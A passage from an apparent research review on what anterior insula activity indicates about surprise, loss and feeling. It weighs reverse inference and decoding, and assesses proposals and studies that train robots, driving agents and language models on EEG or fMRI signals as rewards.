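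Expected gains and losses can separate surprise from the risk prediction error, but only if the experiment also includes results the player was sure of, which score zero on both. An expected gain or loss should produce slightly more activity than a sure result if the region follows surprise, and slightly less if it follows the risk prediction error. Expected losses also help separate feelings from the prediction error, because people dislike a loss even when they see it coming. In the table, an expected loss has 59% of a surprising loss's effect on happiness, but only 25% of its prediction error.

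Henson (2006) calls this reasoning forward inference. The researcher finds conditions under which rival theories predict different patterns of brain activity, then checks which pattern occurs. This requires comparing several conditions, but a single response to one outcome comes from only one.

The experiments so far don't fit any single account well. Anterior insula activity failed the axiomatic test for a signed error, yet in recordings from inside the skull it followed punishment errors more closely than reward errors. Both results could be explained if the region responds to most surprises, but somewhat more often to bad ones.

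### Reasoning backwards from activity

Reverse inference means concluding that a mental state was present because a brain region was active. Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of it in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). In one of his examples, researchers found more activity in the striatum when rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Reverse inference is logically invalid on its own, because even if every surprising loss activated the insula, other events could activate it too.

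In 2011 the *New York Times* ran an opinion piece that used insula activity to argue that people literally love their iPhones. Poldrack (2011), in *NYT Letter to the Editor*, replied with more than 40 colleagues that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies. They added that in studies of decision making, insula activity accompanies negative emotions more often than positive ones, so the same reasoning could have led to the opposite conclusion.

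Poldrack's remedy was to treat the inference as a matter of probability, using Bayes' theorem. If X is the state and A is the activation, then

P(X | A) = P(A | X) × P(X) / P(A)

The probability that an active region reflects a particular mental state depends on how often that state activates the region, how often anything else does, and how common the state was to begin with. Russell Poldrack calculated this probability for Broca's area, a frontal region involved in language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. Language comparisons activated the area 19% of the time, and other comparisons 8% of the time. If the chance that a task involves language starts at 50%, an activation raises it to 69%. This multiplies the odds by 2.3, and by a common convention any factor below 3 is weak evidence.

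Here is the same calculation for the insula, as a hypothetical with invented rates. Suppose that expected outcomes, surprising gains and surprising losses activate the region 10%, 50% and 70% of the time. If all three are equally common, the chance that an activation came from a surprising loss is

0.70 / (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.70) = 0.54

The table also shows what happens when most outcomes are expected ones.

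| Event | Activates the region | Equally common: before → after | Mostly expected: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | 10% | 33% → 8% | 80% → 40% |
| Surprising gain | 50% | 33% → 38% | 10% → 25% |
| Surprising loss | 70% | 33% → 54% | 10% → 35% |

When surprising losses, surprising gains and expected outcomes are equally common, an activation is good evidence of surprise because it almost rules out an expected outcome. It does little to show whether the surprise was a gain or a loss, since it raises the probability of both. When eight outcomes in ten are expected, a surprise is still more likely than not after an activation (60%), but the probability of a surprising loss is only 35%, slightly below the 40% for an expected outcome. The region would have to be far more selective to identify losses reliably. For an activation to indicate a loss with 90% probability when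 the three events are equally common, expected outcomes and surprising gains could each activate the region only about 4% of the time.

### When the inference can work

The psychologist Florian Hutzler defended the practice in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (2014), arguing that researchers can calculate the probabilities for one task instead of for everything people do in scanners. A region that responds to many things in general may respond to only one of them within a given task.

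Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis and pointed out that he had never called the inference worthless. He objected that researchers rarely use it this way, and mostly turn to it in unfamiliar tasks, where they don't know what to expect and have no rates to work from.

Gambling experiments are close to Hutzler's favourable case, since the experimenter sets the odds and can measure how often each result activates the insula. But the experimenter already knows whether the person won, so doesn't need to infer it from the insula. The inference would be more useful for something hidden, such as whether the person was disappointed, though it is much harder to measure how often disappointment activates the insula. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) similarly argues that a pattern that appears when people report anxiety reveals anxiety in someone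 else only if other states don't produce it too.

Despite this criticism, a brain response can help find a hypothesis worth testing, which Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish from using it to justify a conclusion. An insula response after an outcome is a reasonable prompt to ask the person whether something surprised or upset them, but the response alone doesn't show whether it did.

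### How often the insula appears in pooled studies

The real rates are unknown, but meta-analyses give some idea of them. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) pooled 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants and calculated, for each point in the brain, the share of studies that reported a peak within a centimetre. It excluded analyses that had searched only preselected regions, so analyses targeting the insula did not inflate its share.

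Among studies that found more activity for larger gains, 16% reported a peak in the left anterior insula and 20% in the right. Among studies that found more activity for larger losses, 28% reported a peak in the left and 28% in the right. The insula did not reliably show less activity for larger gains or larger losses. Bartra and colleagues therefore suggest that its response is U-shaped, rising with the size of both gains and losses, as a signal of arousal or salience would.

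This is decent evidence that the anterior insula doesn't respond only to losses, but it doesn't show whether the region is responding to surprise or to the importance of the money. The analysis classed each outcome as a reward or a penalty by comparing it with getting nothing, because many of the original studies didn't include enough information to work out what people had expected.

Base rates matter when interpreting an insula response at the moment of an outcome. Of 140 studies that found more activity for better outcomes at that moment, 13% reported a peak in the right anterior insula. Of 55 that found more for worse outcomes, 27% did. A peak there is about twice as likely in the second group, but the first group is much larger, so the two groups contain roughly 18 and 15 studies with a peak. An insula result picked at random from these studies is slightly more likely to show higher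 activity for better outcomes. This is partly because researchers have run many experiments that offer only rewards.

The type of reward may matter too. Bartra and colleagues found no reliable insula response when they looked only at better monetary outcomes. They did find one, on the left, for rewards that people could experience directly, such as drinks, smells, music and pictures, with a peak in 24% of 33 studies. But they found no reliable difference in the insula when they compared the two types directly, so these results only hint that winning money triggers a weaker response.

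A meta-analysis of prediction errors, *Separate neural representations of prediction error valence and surprise* (Fouragnan, Retzler and Philiastides, 2018), placed the anterior insula in a network whose activity tracks how surprising an outcome is, along with the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsal striatum. This network was largely distinct from the one that tracks whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. Of the pooled results, this one supports the surprise account most directly.

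D'Astolfo and Rief (2017), in *Learning about Expectation Violation from Prediction Error Paradigms*, pooled 43 studies to test whether brain responses to prediction errors differ when people can act on the error. The pooled results showed insula activity when participants could change their behaviour after an unexpected outcome, but not when they only watched. The direct comparison found a difference only in a tiny patch of the left insula, nearer the middle than the front, and it disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of places they had tested. The study is therefore weak evidence that the insula response is linked to deciding what to do next.

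The response's location within the anterior insula also affects what it implies. In *Decoding the Role of the Insula in Human Cognition*, Chang, Yarkoni and colleagues (2012) used the database behind their dorsal and ventral map of the insula to compare forward and reverse inference for networks centred on its different parts. The brain map for emotion studies had a correlation of 0.47 with the dorsal anterior network in forward inference, but −0.17 in reverse inference, which accounts for how often other topics activate the same places. Emotional tasks often activate this network, but so do nearly all other tasks.

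The ventral anterior network's correlation with emotion rose from 0.35 to 0.49, so activity there is better evidence of emotion, though tastes and smells also activate it. The dorsal network was more specific to switching between tasks, inhibiting responses and processing errors and feedback. Someone who knows only that "the anterior insula" responded can't tell which of these networks was active.

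These databases work largely by counting words in articles, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the software ignores the direction of a comparison. A paper reporting more activity for losses than for gains can therefore strengthen the link between the region and the word "gain". *Comprehensive investigation of predictive processing*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found that "gain" was the reward-related word most strongly associated with the right anterior insula, but this is hard to interpret as evidence that the region responds more to gains than to losses.

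### Patterns across many places

*Asymmetric coding of reward prediction errors in human insula* reports that insula sites that track good surprises lie among sites that track bad ones, so averaging across them can hide the information an observer wants. Poldrack's analysis suggests looking at smaller areas. Activation in a 4-millimetre-wide cube of Broca's area raised the odds that language was involved by a factor of 4.5, compared with only 1.7 for a cube 40 millimetres wide. He also suggested that sets of regions might be more selective than single ones.

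Recent work gives some reason to expect the same in the insula. Activity in the small patches that Kwon and colleagues found to respond only to unpleasant stimuli should indicate unpleasantness better than activity across the whole anterior insula. But those experiments compared broad kinds of experience, and a patch that responds to pain and unpleasant pictures might not respond to losing £1.

A decoder learns which combination of activity across many places best predicts a state. The program that Xu and colleagues trained to tell rejections from acceptances was 72% accurate using reward prediction errors but no better than chance using affective ones. If the two choices were equally common and the program was equally good at identifying both, 72% is only slightly better than the 69% that Poldrack got from a single region and a database.

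Accuracy figures like this also depend on base rates. Suppose a decoder detects disappointment 72% of the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 28% of the time when it is absent. If people are disappointed by one outcome in ten, only 22% of its detections will be correct. Its practical usefulness depends on its accuracy in people whose data were not used in training, when the state occurs as often as it does in real life. A decoder trained on one person's fine-grained pattern may do much worse on someone else's.

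Even an accurate decoder would not show what the insula does. *What Decoding Can't Do* (Weiskopf, 2021) distinguishes the claim that brain activity reliably indicates a mental process from the claim that it carries out that process. Decoding studies often conflate the two, but a decoder supports only the first. It could predict disappointment by picking up heightened attention, or preparation for the next move, if these usually accompany disappointment. That might be enough for prediction, as long as the association holds in the new setting, but testing whether the insula computes a prediction error requires a different kind of experiment.

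### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Participants could play gambles in which they win or lose the same sum at stated odds of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%, with an independent draw each time so there is nothing to learn. Four comparisons would then show a different pattern of results under each account. In the second and third, the researchers would average wins and losses with equal weight so that the effects of good and bad news cancel out.

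| Comparison | Worse than expected | Surprise | Risk prediction error | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising loss against surprising gain | more | equal | equal | less |
| Results at 50% against sure results | equal | more | equal | equal |
| Expected results at 80/20 odds against sure results | equal | more | less | equal |
| Sure loss against sure gain | equal | equal | equal | less |

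A region that tracks displeasure would show "more" wherever the happiness column has "less". Only the last comparison separates displeasure from a worse-than-expected signal, because a sure loss is unpleasant but no worse than expected.

Losing a pound may matter more to people than winning one, and for that reason alone a region that tracks surprise could seem to respond specifically to losses. Experimenters could adjust the stakes for each person, as *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* did with pleasant and unpleasant liquids.

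Researchers could also analyse wins and losses separately. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* (2022) used this approach. It tested whether activity rose as pain became less expected on trials with pain, and as relief became less expected on trials without it. Part of the insula showed a stronger surprise response to pain received than to pain avoided.

Arousal is the hardest explanation to isolate because surprising results are usually also exciting. Changing the stakes while keeping the odds the same would be of limited help, since a bigger prize also produces a bigger prediction error. Researchers would need arousal ratings or pupil measurements on every trial, and enough trials in which the result was surprising but not arousing, or the reverse.

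To test for feelings, the researchers could use mood carried over from earlier bets. In the happiness equation, the previous trial keeps about 61% of its effect, so an expected loss right after a surprising win leaves a person in roughly the mood they started in, while the same loss after another loss leaves them distinctly unhappy. Both losses have the same odds, amount and prediction error. If the insula responded differently to the two losses, surprise and risk could not explain the difference, though the researchers would still have to check that a run of losses hadn't changed what people expected, whatever odds the screen showed. Participants would also forecast their feelings before the result and rate them afterwards, but only on some trials, because the questions themselves may activate the insula.

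## The case for training AI on brain signals

A brain signal would be useful for training AI systems if it predicted something about people's judgements that ratings leave out, even if the recorded region had no part in forming those judgements. Developers therefore don't need to settle what the anterior insula computes. Proponents of training on brain signals think ratings leave out a great deal.

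When a rater picks one of two answers, the developer learns at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. A rater who strongly prefers answer A and one who can barely tell the answers apart may produce the same data. The choice also doesn't reveal which sentence annoyed the rater, or whether they hesitated. Donoso argues more generally that everything people write, say or choose originates in brain activity, so their actions reflect only part of it. A brain recording is also partial, and noisy, but it could include parts of the evaluation that the rating leaves out.

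Ratings also take effort. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, argue that button presses and comparisons tire people and interrupt what they are doing. Some brain responses are involuntary, such as the error-related potential, an electrical response at the scalp that follows an error a person makes or sees. Someone could therefore give feedback on everything a robot did just by watching it. Donoso makes a similar argument about valuation, which is partly automatic, and expects adding EEG to a rating session to raise its cost only slightly. An fMRI scanner would cost much more, and annotators would have to lie still in it.

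Developers can already avoid most of the effort of collecting human judgements by having a language model do the judging. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, object that people often disagree with the model's judgements, and cite three earlier studies with disagreement rates of up to 10%, 22% and 46%. Using a brain signal would keep a person involved without requiring much effort from them.

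The weak point of the argument is that developers can also just ask people. Donoso takes up a suggestion by Mineault and colleagues that brain data is worth using in two cases: when it costs less than behavioural data, or when behaviour can't reveal the information. This standard is demanding, because even if a brain signal helps an AI system learn, a few ratings might have helped as much. Using an automatic response also has drawbacks as well as benefits. Raters can decide what to tell a developer, but they can't easily withhold a brain response, and Donoso accepts that this kind of training would need stronger consent procedures and privacy protections.

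### Reinforcement learning from human brain

Donoso's name for the proposed method is reinforcement learning from human brain, or RLHB. Annotators would evaluate an AI system's answers much as they do now, but with their brain activity recorded by EEG or fMRI. Training would then push the system to raise the average of this quantity over many prompts x and answers y:

r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

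- r is the score from an ordinary reward model, fitted to people's stated preferences.
- B is a single number derived from a brain signal related to valuation.
- α sets how much the brain signal counts.
- The last term is the usual penalty for drifting away from the reference copy. π is the probability that the system gives answer y, π_ref is the same probability for the reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

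Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 1.5, while the brain signal is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Ignoring the drift penalty, the totals are 2.1 and 1.9 when α is 0.5, so the first answer still wins. When α is 1, the totals are 2.2 and 2.3, so the second answer wins, contrary to the stated preference. Donoso doesn't specify α, although it determines whether the system follows a person's rating or their brain activity when the two disagree.

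During training, the system writes far more answers than people could read in a scanner, so a second model would have to supply most values of B by predicting brain responses to the unread answers. Donoso suggests starting with existing models that predict fMRI activity, then adding EEG to rating sessions developers have already planned, and collecting data on a larger scale only if the early results are good.

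Donoso's proposal lists the insula as one of five regions to record for valuation, along with the ventral striatum, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala. But Donoso's examples of where B could come from don't include the insula or the amygdala. Leaving out the insula makes sense, because the equation treats more of B as better, and the evidence doesn't support treating insula activity that way.

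Other uses that Donoso suggests would suit the insula better. Signs of negative feeling could count against an answer, and signs of surprise could flag answers for people to examine more closely. Flagging surprising answers would require the least information from the insula, since the developer wouldn't need to know whether the surprise was good or bad. A false alarm would also do less damage, because it would waste some of a reviewer's time instead of teaching the system something wrong.

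RLHB is so far only an idea. Donoso's paper reports no experiment, and Donoso works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a Lausanne company that may have a commercial interest in the approach. The paper also proposes using brain signals to guide an AI system's reasoning steps. A conference abstract, *Toward a Reasoning Curriculum for Brain-Trained Foundation Models*, outlines a series of reasoning experiments that could supply the data, but it doesn't report a trained system either.

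### How a brain response becomes a reward

Working systems exist on a smaller scale, mostly in robotics. Donoso cites robot-learning studies with EEG from as early as 2010. In 2020, *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* used scalp EEG to speed up learning in tasks where a robot rarely receives any other reward. More recent studies follow much the same procedure, which Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, describe in detail:

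1. **Record.** People wear EEG caps and watch a robot that sometimes does the wrong thing. The researchers cut out the stretch of EEG after each action and label it "error" or "no error".
2. **Decode.** They train a decoder on these examples. Given a new stretch of EEG, it estimates the probability p that the person saw an error.
3. **Convert.** They turn the probability into a reward, r_h = 0.5 − p.
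4. **Combine.** They add this to the reward from the task itself, r_total = r_task + αr_h, where α again sets how much the brain signal counts.
5. **Train.** The robot learns by trial and error to raise the total.

If the decoder gives a 90% probability that the person saw an error, r_h is −0.4, and with α at 0.3 the robot's reward falls by 0.12. If the probability is 20%, the reward rises by 0.09. An uninformative decoder gives 50%, which leaves the reward unchanged.

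The extra reward helps because the task reward is usually sparse. A robot arm that earns points only when it delivers an object may move aimlessly for thousands of steps before it earns any. An observer can see much earlier that the arm is going the wrong way. However, the formula also gives a small bonus at every step to an arm that never does anything objectionable, even if it never delivers the object.

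### Robot arms trained on replayed recordings

Kim, Shin and Jang tested the procedure on a simulated arm that had to pick up an object and carry it past obstacles to a goal. The EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a robot. For each person, the researchers trained a decoder on the other 11 people's recordings, so it had to work on someone new. They then varied the weight of the brain signal.

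| Weight (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

The arm did best with a weight of 0.3, and with 0.5 it did worse than with no brain signal. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that a heavy weight amplifies the noise in the EEG and makes the arm overcautious, which would explain why it had the fewest collisions at 0.5. The bonus for unobjectionable behaviour could also make the arm overcautious. The differences in success rate are uncertain, because the standard deviations, 0.32 to 0.45, are larger than any gap between the rates. The researchers also say that small and moderate weights reduced collisions, but on average collisions increased at 0.1 and 0.2.

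Kim, Shin and Lee used the same recordings for a similar task, but with a more demanding comparison. They trained one arm on the sparse task reward, one on the task reward plus EEG, and one on a dense reward that also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path. Late in training, the success rates were 0.00 with the sparse reward, 0.39 with EEG and 0.54 with the dense reward. EEG therefore provided about 70% of the dense reward's benefit, without anyone having to work out the ideal path. This is a fairer description than "comparable", as the researchers call the two results.

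The best weight here was 0.7, the highest of the three tested. The conversion formula was different (1 − p instead of 0.5 − p), so the weights in the two studies aren't directly comparable, and a developer couldn't copy a weight from one setup to another.

The two studies are evidence that an arm can learn faster with the extra EEG signal than without it. Neither compared EEG with button presses or ratings, so they don't show whether reading people's brain signals works better than asking them.

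A more serious problem is that the 12 people never saw the simulated arm, so their brains could not have responded to its mistakes. Neither paper explains how the researchers matched the recorded responses to what the arm was doing. If they paired recorded errors with simulated ones, some rule in the software must have already identified the arm's errors, and the EEG only added noise to that rule. If the recordings simply played in order, the reward carried no information about the arm's behaviour, and something else must explain the improvement. A test with shuffled recordings would help distinguish these cases, but neither paper reports one.

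### Driving with a predicted brain response

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the brain response, as Donoso proposes, so they didn't have to replay EEG. They recruited 32 people to drive in virtual reality and analysed data from 20, after excluding those who got motion sickness or didn't engage with the task. In the main scenario, participants followed a car that braked at unpredictable moments. About 300 to 500 milliseconds after it braked, their EEG showed a P3, a positive wave that tends to follow unexpected events. The wave was larger when participants had to brake themselves than when a computer controlled the pedals.

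The researchers divided the braking events into those with a strong response and those with a weak one, then trained a small network to classify them using images of the road. It was right 82% of the time. While a driving program learned in simulation, the network estimated the probability of a strong response to each scene, so this stage didn't require anyone to wear an EEG cap. The researchers subtracted that probability from the program's reward at each step, a penalty of at most 1 point, compared with 100 points for a collision.

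Unlike the robot studies, this one compared brain signals with ordinary human feedback. Three people watched 2,000 pairs of two-second clips and said which driving they preferred, which took about ten hours. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it in place of the brain-based network. The driving score combines the distance covered with penalties for collisions and has a maximum of 100.

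| Source of extra reward | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 45 |
| Human comparisons | 66 | 49 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 | 57 |

This is the best result so far for the view that brain signals can compete with ratings, but the 13-point advantage could easily be chance. The researchers trained five models with different random starting points, and the standard deviations for the braking task were 31 points with the brain signal and 39 with human comparisons.

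The saving in human effort is also doubtful. Each participant drove four sessions of about six minutes in the braking scenario, which comes to eight hours for the 20 people whose data the researchers used, not counting the left-turn sessions, the time spent fitting caps or the participants they excluded. The network works only for the scenario it was trained on, so a new scenario would need new recordings. The same may be true of a reward model fitted to clips.

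It is also unclear whether the brain data caused the improvement. The network learned to recognise road scenes in which drivers had reacted strongly. A network trained to recognise sudden braking, without EEG data, might have given the driving program much the same warning, but Zhuang and colleagues didn't test one.

I take from this study that the brain signal didn't have to convey much. A P3 doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, and the participants weren't judging anyone's driving.

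Penalizing surprise made sense in driving because most surprises on the road are dangerous. A surprising answer from a chatbot might be a mistake or a very good idea, so the same penalty could easily teach the chatbot to give dull answers.

### A language model trained on readers' EEG

Harada and Oseki applied the approach to text. They used an existing dataset in which 12 people read about 400 sentences from film reviews while researchers recorded their EEG and eye movements. Each sentence already had a positive, neutral or negative label. Harada and Oseki paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and trained a decoder to score the positive sentence higher. They used the same kind of formula that developers use to fit reward models to human comparisons.

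The decoder was itself a language model, Llama-3-8B, which received both the words and the EEG recorded as people read them. It picked the positive sentence 82.9% of the time, compared with 79.3% when it received only the words and 75.4% when random noise replaced the EEG. The noise test, a control that the robot studies lack, suggests that the EEG contained relevant information. But adding the EEG to the words raised the rate by only 3.6 percentage points, so most of the "brain-derived" preference came from the text.

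They then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, a small, old language model, to write positive film reviews. The method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred texts more likely relative to the rejected ones without using a reward model. To compare sources of feedback fairly, they used the same 506 sentence pairs for each. GPT-4o judged the EEG-trained model's reviews to be more positive than the untrained model's. The EEG-trained model did about as well as, or slightly better than, models trained on human ratings or on the text-only decoder.

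Similar results are to be expected, since all three sources were meant to identify the more positive sentence and must have agreed on many of the pairs. The test therefore can't show that EEG captures anything that ratings miss. The decoder also didn't learn what the readers liked, because its training labels described the tone of the sentence, and a reader can recognise a glowing review of a film they hated.

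The trained model learned to be positive whether or not that made sense. One prompt was the start of a review in which the reviewer asked whether anyone really needed a 77-minute film on its subject. The model replied "Absolutely!" and went on to praise the players of a "great team". It had been trained to produce positive language, and using EEG did not correct this problem.

Harada and Oseki argue that their method could reduce the need for labels, because a trained decoder can score new recordings without them. That would save effort only if reading in an EEG cap is easier than reading and clicking a button. They acknowledge that they tested only one simple task and that the results may not carry over to larger models.

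### Live feedback in virtual reality

In both studies of the simulated robot arm, and in the driving and film-review studies, the recording ended before the AI system started learning. Gehrke, Koselevs and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroadaptive Haptics*, used live EEG and compared it with ratings from the same people. Participants wore a glove that could vibrate and picked up objects in virtual reality. For each grasp, a learning program chose between four kinds of feedback: a colour change alone, or a colour change with a sound, a vibration, or both. Its goal was to find the kind that felt most consistent with the real world.

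Each person first completed 140 trials and rated every one with a slider. The researchers used these ratings to train a decoder for each person to tell high-rated trials from low-rated ones, using the EEG from the first 600 milliseconds after the grasp. The decoder was right about 70% of the time. In the next two blocks, the program learned from either the slider or the decoder, and stopped when it had chosen the same option five times in a row.

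The preprint's abstract called the program's performance "comparable across feedback sources" and concluded that neural feedback could guide personalisation effectively. The journal version, *Neuroadaptive haptics* (2025), is much more cautious. Among the eight people who completed both blocks, the program settled on the right option for three when it used their ratings and for two when it used their EEG. Picking one of the four options at random would be right for two of the eight on average, so the two sources were comparable mainly in that neither worked well.

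The program took the same number of steps on average with both sources, but the difference varied so much between people that the researchers couldn't show the two were equivalent, even to within five steps. They attribute this to the small number of trials, since the program usually had only 25 to 30 steps to learn from noisy rewards. The "right" option was also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers defined it as the one with the highest average rating in the first block, but people's ratings of two of the options rose during the session.

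This experiment has the fairest design of the group because the same people gave the same program both kinds of feedback live. But the brain signal didn't remove the need for ratings, since each participant had to give 140 of them before the decoder could replace the slider for a few dozen trials.

### Decoding without training an agent

Some studies stop after the decoding step. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded brain signals for a planned system called NEURO-LOOP, but did not use them to train an agent. They recorded 25 participants with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen. The participants watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. When they were watching, the software sometimes switched from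 performing well to performing badly.

The decoders had to judge how well the agent was doing from several seconds of recording. Their performance is given as an F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected. With two categories, good and poor, the average F1 was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. With a third category for the worst play, it was 46%, compared with 33% for guessing.

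These averages are for people whose data helped train the decoders. For new people, the two-category scores ranged from 44% to 54% across the tasks, which is no better than guessing. Further training on about a fifth of a new person's data raised the average from 49% to 55%. The scores for people in the training data may be too high, because the recordings were cut into overlapping windows, and near-copies of the same window could have ended up in both the training and the test data.

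The decoders also learned to predict how well the agent was playing, which the software already recorded, rather than what the person thought of it. To be worth having, the signal would need to work in tasks where nobody can define good performance and researchers would therefore have to get their labels from people.

Participants reported less mental workload when they watched than when they played, which gives some support to the argument about effort. But the study didn't compare watching with rating, and some participants called watching "boring". Santaniello and colleagues suspect that low engagement weakened the signal. If so, feedback that takes no effort may be worse because people stop paying attention.

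*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, describes the aim as using "the intrinsic human reward system" and lists a real-time test with a learning agent as future work.

### How close this work comes to the insula

None of these systems learned from insula activity. Santaniello and colleagues recorded the prefrontal cortex, and the others used scalp EEG. The insula may have contributed a little to those recordings, but none of the researchers tried to isolate its signal. Donoso also mentions a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that used EEG to align image generation with people's preferences.

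The nearest precedent Donoso cites is a 2025 study by Aquino and colleagues, who used recordings from inside the skull to guide a model in a decision-making task. Their electrodes were in the cingulate cortex, possibly including the anterior part, which is often active together with the dorsal anterior insula. The study suggests that evaluative signals from deep in the brain can somewhat help a learning system, but recording them required surgery, which developers could hardly ask paid annotators to undergo.

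## Whether insula activity can be recorded well enough to train on

Without surgery, developers would have to record the insula from outside the head. The methods cheap enough to use with hundreds of annotators are the worst at picking up its activity.

### Five ways to record one fold of cortex

| Method | Reach into the anterior insula | Timing | Cost and setting | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
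| fMRI | All of it, in cubes of 2–3 mm | Seconds | Expensive; fixed scanner | Most adults |
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Weak and blurred | Milliseconds | Expensive; shielded room | Most adults |
| Scalp EEG | Weak, mixed with other regions | Milliseconds | Cheap; portable | Almost anyone |
| Light-based recording | Practically none | Seconds | Fairly cheap; portable | Almost anyone |
| Intracranial EEG | Direct, within millimetres of a contact | Milliseconds | Surgery; hospital stay | Patients who need the electrodes anyway |

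The cheap methods do badly because they measure signals at the scalp. Voltages spread out as they pass through fluid, bone and skin, so a scalp electrode records a blend of sources, and signals from the cortex just under the skull mask most of those from deeper areas. Bone barely distorts magnetic fields, so MEG gives a sharper picture, but those fields also weaken quickly with distance. Optical methods do worst, because most light is scattered or absorbed within the first couple of centimetres and the insula lies deeper, behind the lobes that cover it. NEURO-LOOP's sensors could therefore record the outer prefrontal cortex but not the insula.

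fMRI doesn't have this problem. The scanner varies its magnetic field across the head and uses the variation to work out where each signal came from, which works for buried tissue as well. The price is a very large magnet that takes one person at a time, lying still. Some people can't go in at all: Korucuoglu, Harms and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Neural Correlates of Response Inhibition and Error Monitoring*, excluded volunteers with metal in their bodies, dental braces, claustrophobia or a current pregnancy. Donoso calls brain-imaging data "heterogeneous and expensive" and proposes saving it for a few high-value steps in training.

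Tong (2026), in *Emerging insights in human brain and behavior from intracranial recordings*, found 15 studies of reward that used electrodes inside the skull. They were published between 2009 and 2024 and had about 12 participants each. Only three of them, by Gueguen, Hoy and Man and their colleagues, covered the insula, with 40 patients in total.

### What the best recordings pick up

Even when recorded from inside the insula, a single response is hard to decode. Man and colleagues measured how well a decoder could distinguish higher from lower reward prediction errors on individual trials of the card game. In the anterior insula, its AUC was 0.56, meaning that given one trial of each kind, it would rank them correctly 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For risk prediction errors, the AUC was 0.54.

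This is partly because the researchers had removed the overlap with other quantities, including whether the patient had won. A developer wouldn't need to do that and could use the overlapping information too. That might not help much, though, because the anterior insula wasn't among the six regions from which the researchers decoded wins and losses.

The decoder also had the advantage of using the pooled contacts of all ten patients as if they came from one brain. A training system would have to read one annotator at a time.

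### What noise costs

How much does it matter if a label is often wrong? Information theory gives a simple answer for labels with two values, such as "good" and "bad". If a label is right with probability q, the information it carries, in bits, is

I = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A label carries one bit of information if it is always right and none if it is chosen by coin toss. The table compares four levels of accuracy. Xu and colleagues reached the 72% level when they decoded reward errors from fMRI. The last row is roughly the accuracy that corresponds to an AUC of 0.56, if responses on the two kinds of trial are normally distributed with equal variance.

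| Label accuracy | Bits per label | Labels needed to match one at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 72% | 0.14 | 4 |
| 65% | 0.07 | 8 |
| 54.4% | 0.006 | 95 |

Near 50% accuracy, the information in each label shrinks with the square of the decoder's margin above chance, so a decoder with half the margin needs about four times as many labels.

Suppose a developer could collect 10,000 clicks that are right 90% of the time. To match them, the developer would need about 80,000 brain labels that are right 65% of the time. Collecting those at two a minute would take roughly 670 hours in a scanner.

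The calculation assumes that good and bad answers are equally common, that the decoder is equally likely to misclassify either kind, that its errors are independent, and that training uses all the information in the labels. A developer who took a majority vote over repeated recordings for the same answer would need 17 recordings at 65% accuracy to reach 90%, because a vote ignores the size of the majority. The recordings would have to come from 17 different people. An answer no longer surprises someone the second time they read it, so if the insula responds to surprise, a repeat recording from the same person would measure something else.

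The independence assumption matters most. Write each measurement as the true value s, plus a bias b that is the same every time, plus random noise e:

m = s + b + e

Averaging n measurements shrinks the typical size of the noise by a factor of √n. It does nothing to b.

A decoder's accuracy score doesn't show whether its errors are random or biased, and biased errors can make a more accurate decoder worse for training. Suppose that one answer in five is a pleasant surprise, and that a decoder labels every strong insula response as displeasure. It mislabels all the pleasant surprises but gets everything else right, so it is 80% accurate. An AI system trained on its labels would learn to avoid pleasant surprises, and more labels would only reinforce this. A decoder with 65% accuracy and random errors would work better, because with enough labels the errors average out and good answers score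 higher than bad ones. The biased decoder is a real possibility for the insula, because researchers dispute whether good and bad surprises produce similar responses there.

### Scanning the same person again

A developer would also want an annotator's responses to mean the same thing next month. Researchers usually measure this with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, the share of the variation in a set of scans that comes from stable differences between people:

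ICC = variation between people / (variation between people + variation within a person)

Test–retest reliability is usually rated poor below 0.4, fair from 0.4 to 0.59, good from 0.6 to 0.74, and excellent above that. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* cites a meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues that found an average of 0.397 for fMRI tasks, which is just within the poor range.

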